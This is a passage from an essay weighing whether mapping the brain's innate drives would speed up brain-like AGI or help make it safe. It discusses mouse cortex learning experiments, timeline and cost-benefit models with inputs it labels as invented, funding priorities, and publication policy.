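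Mapping the cortex would be much more valuable, and researchers are beginning to collect the data. Before slicing up their cubic millimetre of visual cortex, the mouse team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in it. Researchers could go further by recording a mouse's neurons every day while it learned a skill, then mapping the connections between them. They could then test which learning rules would produce the mapped wiring from the recorded activity.

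Researchers would still see the wiring only once, because making the map destroys the brain. In flies, they can partly overcome this by comparing the same neuron in different animals. If Byrnes is right that the cortex starts out untrained, two mice have no matching cortical neurons to compare. Researchers would have to infer the initial wiring, and several learning rules might fit equally well. In 2023, Byrnes wrote that connectomics helps cortex research only slightly, but he was thinking mainly of wiring. He may have underestimated the value of maps that come with a long record of activity.

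### Individual teaching signals in the mouse cortex

Researchers can study how the cortex learns without waiting for any of these maps. One of the most direct attempts so far used neither a connectome nor any new knowledge of drives.

AI systems mostly learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. Neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could send such specific instructions. Mark Harnett, whose MIT laboratory ran the experiment, contrasts these instructions with signals like dopamine, which reach large groups of neurons at once. "Reinforcement learning via neuromodulators works, but it's inefficient," he says in MIT's account of the study. Learning from such broad signals is much like keeping whichever changes happen to help, instead of working out how to correct the error.

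To look for individual signals, one has to know which neurons ought to change and in which direction. For an ordinary skill, nobody does. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by inventing a skill. They gave six thirsty mice control over a striped pattern on a screen:

1. They chose eight or ten neurons in one area of each mouse's cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups, called P+ and P−.
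2. A computer subtracted the average activity of the P− neurons from that of the P+ neurons. The larger the difference, the closer the stripes turned to horizontal.
3. If the stripes reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. If not, the screen went black for three seconds.

At the start, the target was set at a level the mice could hit about half the time. They improved over two weeks, mostly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons.

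The researchers suspected that teaching signals arrive at a neuron's far dendrites, the branches that collect input a long way from the cell body. They measured how large each burst of activity was in both places and calculated

R = d − (a·s + b)

where s is the size of the burst near the cell body, d is its size in the far dendrite, and a and b describe the usual relation between the two in that neuron. If a burst of 10 near the cell body usually comes with 6 in the dendrite, a dendritic burst of 8 gives R = +2. Something must have boosted the dendrite.

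In all six mice, the dendrites of P+ neurons had larger bursts when the stripes were turning towards the target, and those of P− neurons had larger bursts when the stripes were turning away. A single broadcast signal would have boosted both groups at the same moments. When the team activated inhibitory neurons that act on the far dendrites in another group of mice, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn properly.

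The finding, which *Nature* published in February 2026, is important but doesn't yet provide a learning algorithm. A computer using the dendrites' signals from just before the end of a trial could tell success from failure only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The inhibitory neurons also made the recorded cells less active in general, which might itself have interfered with learning. Francioni and colleagues say that the dendrites' activity may partly reflect what the mouse is doing at the moment rather than instructions for later change. They also don't know where the signals come from. Dopamine is one possible source, so the steering subsystem could still be involved.

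To run the experiment, the researchers needed to know that thirsty mice like sugar water, but not how the hypothalamus produces thirst, as Byrnes's cheese example would suggest.

Other groups are working on the same problem. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice learned to pull a water spout towards themselves using the activity of one neuron, while researchers monitored hundreds of its neighbours. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, from September 2026, reports strong activity in the far dendrites when a mouse corrects a movement. Most of this activity came after the correction had begun, which suggests a role in learning from the mistake, but its link to lasting change in individual neurons is still unclear. AI researchers are also interested. *Local processors*, an October 2026 review, describes a learning rule in which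 each artificial neuron compares a teaching signal at its far dendrites with the ordinary input near its cell body, then adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. Unlike backpropagation, this rule wouldn't need a new calculation across the whole network for every correction.

So much research on how the cortex learns is already under way that cancelling a drive map would do little to keep the cortex's learning algorithm undiscovered. That research also makes it less likely that scientists will understand the drives first, as Byrnes wants. Nobody has a full account of either subsystem, but research on learning has more people, more money and a theory from AI to test. If researchers discover the learning algorithm first, a later map of the drives can't reveal it, but the builders of brain-like AGI may already be choosing reward functions without that map.

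## How much sooner AGI might come, and whether the risk can be reduced

A discovery about innate drives would make AGI arrive sooner only if drives were the last thing its builders lacked, the builders used the discovery, and they hadn't already found a way to do without it. Even then, anyone opposed to mapping would have to show that the harm from AGI arriving sooner outweighed the benefits of the map.

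### The last missing piece

Brain-like AGI has to wait for its learning algorithm or its drives, whichever comes last. Engineers would then have to run, debug and train the whole system, which Byrnes expects to add only a couple of years. If the learning algorithm is ready in year L, adequate drives are ready in year D, and the engineering takes E years, AGI arrives in year

T = max(L, D) + E

A map that brought the drives forward from D to D′ would save this many years:

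max(L, D) − max(L, D′)

The dates in this table are invented.

| Learning algorithm (L) | Drives without a map (D) | Drives with a map (D′) | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2032 | 2029 | 0 |
| 2035 | 2040 | 2037 | 3 |
| 2035 | 2037 | 2030 | 2 |

With the dates in the bottom row, the map provides the drives seven years early, but AGI comes only two years sooner because it also needs the learning algorithm, which arrives later.

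Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to come last, since he thinks a merely capable steering subsystem may be easy to build. If Marblestone is right that AI researchers have neglected training signals, the drives are more likely to come last. That would happen only if brain-like AGI needed signals that engineers don't already have, engineers failed to find them by trial and error or automatic search, and somebody discovered the learning algorithm in the meantime. If these conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of all three would be one in eight.

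That calculation may make mapping look too safe, because better drives could also save time by making training cheaper. Suppose engineers know how to build an AGI but can't yet afford the computing power to train it. If the computing power available to them doubles every d months, and better drives cut the amount they need by a factor of k, the drives save

d × log₂ k

months. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, cite an estimate that the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. With a doubling time of eight months, drives that halved the training would save eight months, and drives that cut it to an eighth would save 24. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the same eightfold cut would save six years. Nobody has measured k for a drive taken from the brain, so these figures show only how a gain in efficiency turns into time.

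### Whether the results would come in time

In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (about 2031 to 2051), though it might come earlier or later than that. He had earlier told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he didn't expect AGI that year or the next. He thought a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would be doing Nobel-level research in 2027 was very unlikely to come true.

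Forecasts for AI of any kind matter too, because powerful AI built from language models could make the question of brain-like AGI moot. In late 2025, Marblestone told Patel that he guessed roughly ten years. He accepted that mapping would be "not super practical and relevant" in a world like *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He finds language models strangely unlike the brain, but he doesn't claim that they can't lead to powerful AI, and says he has no very strong opinion.

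Mapping would take much of the time that these forecasts allow. Marblestone and Payne want five years to map five brains. Marblestone told Patel that getting the maps and understanding the steering subsystem within ten years would take "a really big push", costing hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars.

If the money arrived in 2027, the maps were finished in 2032, and scientists needed four more years to turn them into rules that an engineer could program, engineers would have the results in 2036. If brain-like AGI were equally likely in every year of Byrnes's range, there would be a 75% chance that it was still to come. That chance would fall to 45% if the last step took ten years instead of four. On Marblestone's own timeline, AGI would arrive in about 2035, a year before engineers had the results even on the faster schedule.

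The cost of mapping a brain could fall enough to change the schedule. Most whole-brain maps so far have come from electron microscopes, whose grey images make it easy for software to confuse one thin fibre with another. People had to correct the map of the fruit fly's brain by hand, which took 33 person-years. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that hand correction would use up over 97% of the budget for a mouse brain. Payne's E11 Bio is developing a method that uses ordinary light. Researchers make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which works like a colour code, and swell the tissue so that a light microscope can see fine detail. If the codes made hand correction unnecessary, each mouse brain might cost about $7 million, roughly a thousand times cheaper than before, once a laboratory had spent $10 million on equipment. Marblestone gave Patel a more cautious target,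 in the low tens of millions.

A map of only the human steering subsystem might eventually be affordable. Byrnes estimates that the subsystem makes up less than a tenth of the brain, or under 130 cubic centimetres. Mineault and colleagues think light microscopy could eventually cost less than $1 million per cubic centimetre, which would put the total below $130 million. But nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal's brain by this method, and the total doesn't include the experiments needed to find out what the circuits do.

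AI could shorten the work by tracing neurons more accurately or proposing what a circuit computes. But an AI that could do ten years of neuroscience in one year could probably also search directly for learning algorithms and reward functions, so its owners would have less need of a map to make AI more capable. They might still need one to make AI compassionate, because they have no simple way to test whether they have found the right reward.

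### Who would use the results

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level AI, has proposed a design with an obvious place for innate drives. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. One part of the module that computes this cost is hard-wired, so learning can't change it. Another part learns to predict the hard-wired part's future output. LeCun suggests that the hard-wired part could make an agent feel good when it meets something new, which would encourage curiosity, or when it sees joy in nearby people, which would encourage empathy. An engineer working on such a system could use either half of a drive map.

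Silver and Sutton also want agents that learn mainly from their own experience, but they need biology less because they would reward things that people can already measure and use feedback from users to decide which measurements count. They would probably adopt a curiosity rule if it made their agents learn faster, whatever they believed about the hypothalamus.

Some organisations have an interest in both safety and capability. Astera, the nonprofit research institute that employs Byrnes, also funds research on brain-inspired AI. Its *Residency* page lists neuroscience, AI and AI safety under the heading "Neuro-AI". Marblestone told Patel that Astera had launched a neuroscience project based on the work of Doris Tsao. Tsao, who studies vision, has ideas for systems that would need less training because their design already assumes that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. An institute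 like this could make sure that capability researchers hear about safety, but knowledge of how a useful drive works could also pass from one group to the other within days.

Flourish, which hopes to find the brain's core algorithm, has the money to act on new findings. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that investors including Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm valued it at $2.5 billion. Flourish promises AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop, which suggests that it focuses more on how neurons compute than on what the brain rewards.

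The large AI companies may be slower to become interested. Marblestone said he had tried to get AI laboratories to fund this kind of neuroscience seven or eight years before the interview, without much success. Patel suggested that he try again and tell them the project would help explain how AI works as well as help with safety. That pitch might well raise more money, but a company that paid for the map to improve its AI would have a strong reason to look first for the drives that would make AI more capable.

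The neglect of reward functions that Byrnes criticizes would slow both the harmful and the safe use of a map, but it would probably slow the safe use more. A developer can test a curiosity rule in a week and see whether scores go up. A compassion drive might lower scores, and its value might not be visible until the agent was powerful enough to hurt people.

### Weighing lost time against safety

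A small model can show how these considerations fit together. All its inputs are invented. Suppose that brain-like AGI is what arrives first, and let

- b be the chance that knowledge of the drives is the last missing piece;
- m be the number of months by which AGI then comes sooner, here 24;
- h be the added risk of catastrophe for each month of lost preparation, here 0.2 percentage points;
- s be the risk that the map removes by helping developers build humane motives, here 3 percentage points.

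The expected harm is b × m × h, or 4.8b percentage points. It equals the benefit of 3 percentage points when b = 0.625.

| Chance that drives come last (b) | Added risk | Risk removed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 points | 3 points | 2.52 points safer |
| 0.625 | 3 points | 3 points | None |
| 0.7 | 3.36 points | 3 points | 0.36 points more dangerous |

With these inputs, mapping is worthwhile unless b, the probability that the drives are what holds AGI back, exceeds 0.625. For b to be that high, each of the three things that would make the drives come last would need a probability of about 85%. The evidence on curiosity makes that hard to believe, because engineers already have several workable formulas for it and can search for more. But the threshold depends heavily on the inputs, and would fall to about 0.21 if s were 1 point instead of 3.

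The value of h is the hardest to defend. At 0.2 points a month, five more years of preparation would remove 12 points of risk. Someone who thinks safety research is going well might choose a higher figure, and at 0.5 the harm exceeds the benefit once b passes 0.25. Byrnes is much more pessimistic, and Shapira reports that he puts the chance of AI doom at 90%. Someone with that view might think extra months achieve little until somebody finds a good reward function, which would make h low and s high. If h were 0.05, the harm could not exceed 1.2 points, even if the drives were certain to come last.

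Some months also matter more than others. In Shapira's interview, Byrnes claims that getting from an early version of AGI to superintelligence would take only 30 person-years. A team of 120 could do that in three months. If he is right, safety researchers would have little time to study actual AGI before it became dangerous, and would depend on what they had worked out beforehand. The model also leaves out any benefits earlier AGI might bring, such as curing diseases.

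It may seem that anyone who doubts brain-like AGI should worry less about mapping, and so be readier to fund it. But doubt reduces the harm and the benefit by the same proportion. If p is the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, the net reduction in risk is

p × (s − b × m × h)

With b = 0.1 and p = 0.3, this comes to 0.76 points. With p = 0.05, it falls to 0.13 points. That is still positive, so a lower p makes the map a worse use of money but doesn't make it dangerous.

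The balance of risk and benefit changes if the knowledge also helps agents built from language models. Developers already give such models curiosity bonuses, so they might also use a better rule from the brain. Suppose the knowledge brought AGI forward by one month whenever language models reached it first, and did nothing for their safety. The added risk would be (1 − p) × 0.2 points. That is 0.14 points if p = 0.3, much less than the benefit, but 0.19 points if p = 0.05, slightly more than the benefit. The people with most reason to worry are therefore those who think brain-like AGI is unlikely, expect its drives to be useful anyway, and think a better understanding of compassion wouldn't help make language models safe.

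The model treats b and s as separate, but they may rise together. If engineers can't invent good drives for learning, they probably can't invent compassion either, so a map would be more useful to safety researchers too. Anyone who argues for a higher b should therefore also reconsider s. If b were 0.7 and s rose to 5, for example, the added risk of 3.36 points would again be smaller than the risk removed.

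Scientists may work out curiosity years before compassion, which would make the map more likely to do net harm. Results that come after AGI bring neither harm nor benefit, so a delay that affected every drive equally would not change whether the map does more harm than good, but an unequal delay could. Suppose the curiosity results have an 80% chance of coming in time and the compassion results only 40%. The harm becomes 0.8 × 4.8b and the benefit becomes 0.4 × 3, so they are equal when b is about 0.31, half its earlier value. If funders can get scientists to understand compassion sooner, or curiosity later, they can make the map safer without knowing exactly how likely the drives are to come last.

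### Studying social drives first

The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, who include Marblestone and Payne, is the most detailed guide to funding neuroscience for AI safety. They judge each approach "with a preference toward approaches that positively impact safety while not drastically increasing capability", and warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. They want researchers to copy human traits selectively, leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power.

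They apply this principle less strictly to reward functions. The roadmap has no section on dual use, and it uses the term for the misuse of advanced AI agents. When they assess the proposal to work out the brain's reward functions, they list difficulties such as scarce data and the complexity of human motives, but they don't consider that success might make AI more capable. Yet the benefits they hope for include safer exploration and knowledge that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and an agent with both would be more capable as well as safer.

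A funder following the principle could pay for research on social circuits before research on curiosity. Mineault and colleagues note that scientists understand the brain's food rewards fairly well but know little about the circuits for affection, parental care and other social instincts. In the model, a hypothetical broad project with b = 0.3 and s = 3 would reduce risk by 1.56 points. A project that concentrated on social drives would reduce risk by 1.78 points if it halved b to 0.15 and lowered s to 2.5.

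A funder can limit research to particular circuits more easily in experiments than in mapping. A laboratory can switch on only the neurons that make isolation unpleasant, whereas imaging the hypothalamus records every circuit in it. The funder could still decide which circuits its own scientists try to explain, but other people could use the same images to study curiosity.

Some social drives are also safer to study than others. Sympathy would be a good one to study first, because it seems less likely than the desire for approval to help an agent learn. Research on how animals become interested in each other would be riskier, since it could easily explain part of curiosity. Scientists would need to revise any ranking of drives by risk as they learned what the circuits do.

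Other laboratories will also keep studying curiosity for their own reasons, including medical ones, so a safety funder that avoided it would remove only its own contribution. But compassion research has fewer sponsors, so the funder's money might make more difference there anyway. Funding compassion research instead seems to be the easiest of the precautions, since it requires no secrecy and mostly involves safety researchers studying what they already say they care about.

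### Paying for interpretation instead of tools

Cheaper mapping tools also help people who want to understand the cortex. A funder could therefore pay scientists to interpret existing data and cell atlases, and leave tool-building to others.

Marblestone prefers the opposite order. He told Patel that E11 Bio began with technology because of what happened in genetics. The first human genome cost about $3 billion. Companies then competed to read DNA more cheaply, and the price fell about a million-fold in ten years. He hopes the price of brain mapping will fall in a similar way, which would have both benefits and drawbacks for a safety funder. If mapping a mouse brain cost $7 million, the $500 million that Flourish has raised would pay for about 70, and the company could concentrate on whatever part of them it liked.

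Interpretation is easier to direct. Scientists who spend five years working out how a circuit in the hypothalamus produces parental care will mostly learn about parental care. They might also make compassion usable sooner, which matters a lot in the model. But they would still need data. Byrnes has spent years developing hypotheses about human social instincts from published research, and says that testing them now requires connectomes and other experiments. Mineault and colleagues likewise say some of the most promising approaches are impossible today because neuroscience lacks tools and data.

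The tools may also be developed without a safety funder's money. The US government and Google already support mapping projects, and Marblestone had heard rumours of new companies. If the tools are coming anyway, declining to pay for them would delay them very little, and a funder could do more good by ensuring that someone uses them on the hypothalamus. A reasonable compromise would be to pay for data on steering regions, using the cheapest method available, and for enough scientists to interpret it, without paying to make the method cheaper for everyone.

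### Delaying or restricting publication

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is the risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if it is already public, because people then learn which of the many things they could try is worth their time.

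A database of drive circuits, if it is a hazard at all, would be one of the first kind. But the idea behind it is already public. Patel published his interview with Marblestone under the line "The brain's secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture." Any AI company that follows the field has heard that it should look for better reward functions and where in the brain to look, so keeping the data private now would withhold only the details.

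The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI, tried a much stricter policy. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it had a particular reason to publish. It worried that a better understanding of how minds work could help people build AGI as well as make it safe. It also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. It accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit and collaborate.

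Two years later, MIRI reported slow progress, and its leaders began looking for other approaches. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Shapira describes it as having "kind of given up" on solving the technical problem, though it still has some researchers. The problem may have been too hard even without secrecy, but few outsiders could check the research for mistakes or judge whether it had ever been dangerous. The episode therefore provides no evidence that secrecy delayed AGI, but it gives some reason to think that a small group working in private can spend years on an approach that fails.

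Secrecy would be even more difficult for brain mapping. MIRI's researchers needed little equipment, whereas a mapping project needs expensive machines, many laboratories and probably public money. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required the scientists it funds to plan for sharing their data. Volunteers were able to help correct the map of the fly's brain because it was open to them. Mineault and colleagues want brain data in formats that suit machine learning so that AI safety researchers can use it easily, but those formats would make it just as easy for everyone else in AI to use.

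Outside review matters more for research on compassion circuits than on curiosity circuits. If scientists misunderstand a curiosity circuit, engineers will find out when their agent learns slowly, but an agent built on a misunderstood compassion circuit might behave well in every test and still not care about people. Many experts with different theories would have to examine the evidence about a compassion circuit before anyone relied on it, and a private project would have trouble finding them.

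A more practical policy would treat the map differently from the rules that people extract from it. Publishing the wiring alone does little immediate harm, because the wiring is hard to use, and it lets others check the work. A short formula that made agents learn ten times faster would be much riskier, since a developer could copy it in an afternoon and nobody could take it back. Scientists could agree in advance to show such a result to a few safety researchers and outside engineers before publishing it, and they could publish findings about compassion immediately.

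To find out whether a drive makes agents more capable, somebody has to build it into an agent and test it, which produces the knowledge that the reviewers might want to hold back. A delay also helps only until another laboratory finds the same rule, and with public maps that might not take long. In the model, AGI arrives 24 months sooner, and a one-year delay would at best halve that gain.

The alternative to an open map may be a private one. Marblestone told Patel that a company might be able to raise money for connectomics by linking it to AI. Nonprofit projects of the kind he supports commit to publishing, but a company would not have to. It could use the curiosity circuits in its products without examining the compassion circuits, and the safety researchers who most wanted to study the compassion circuits would need its permission.
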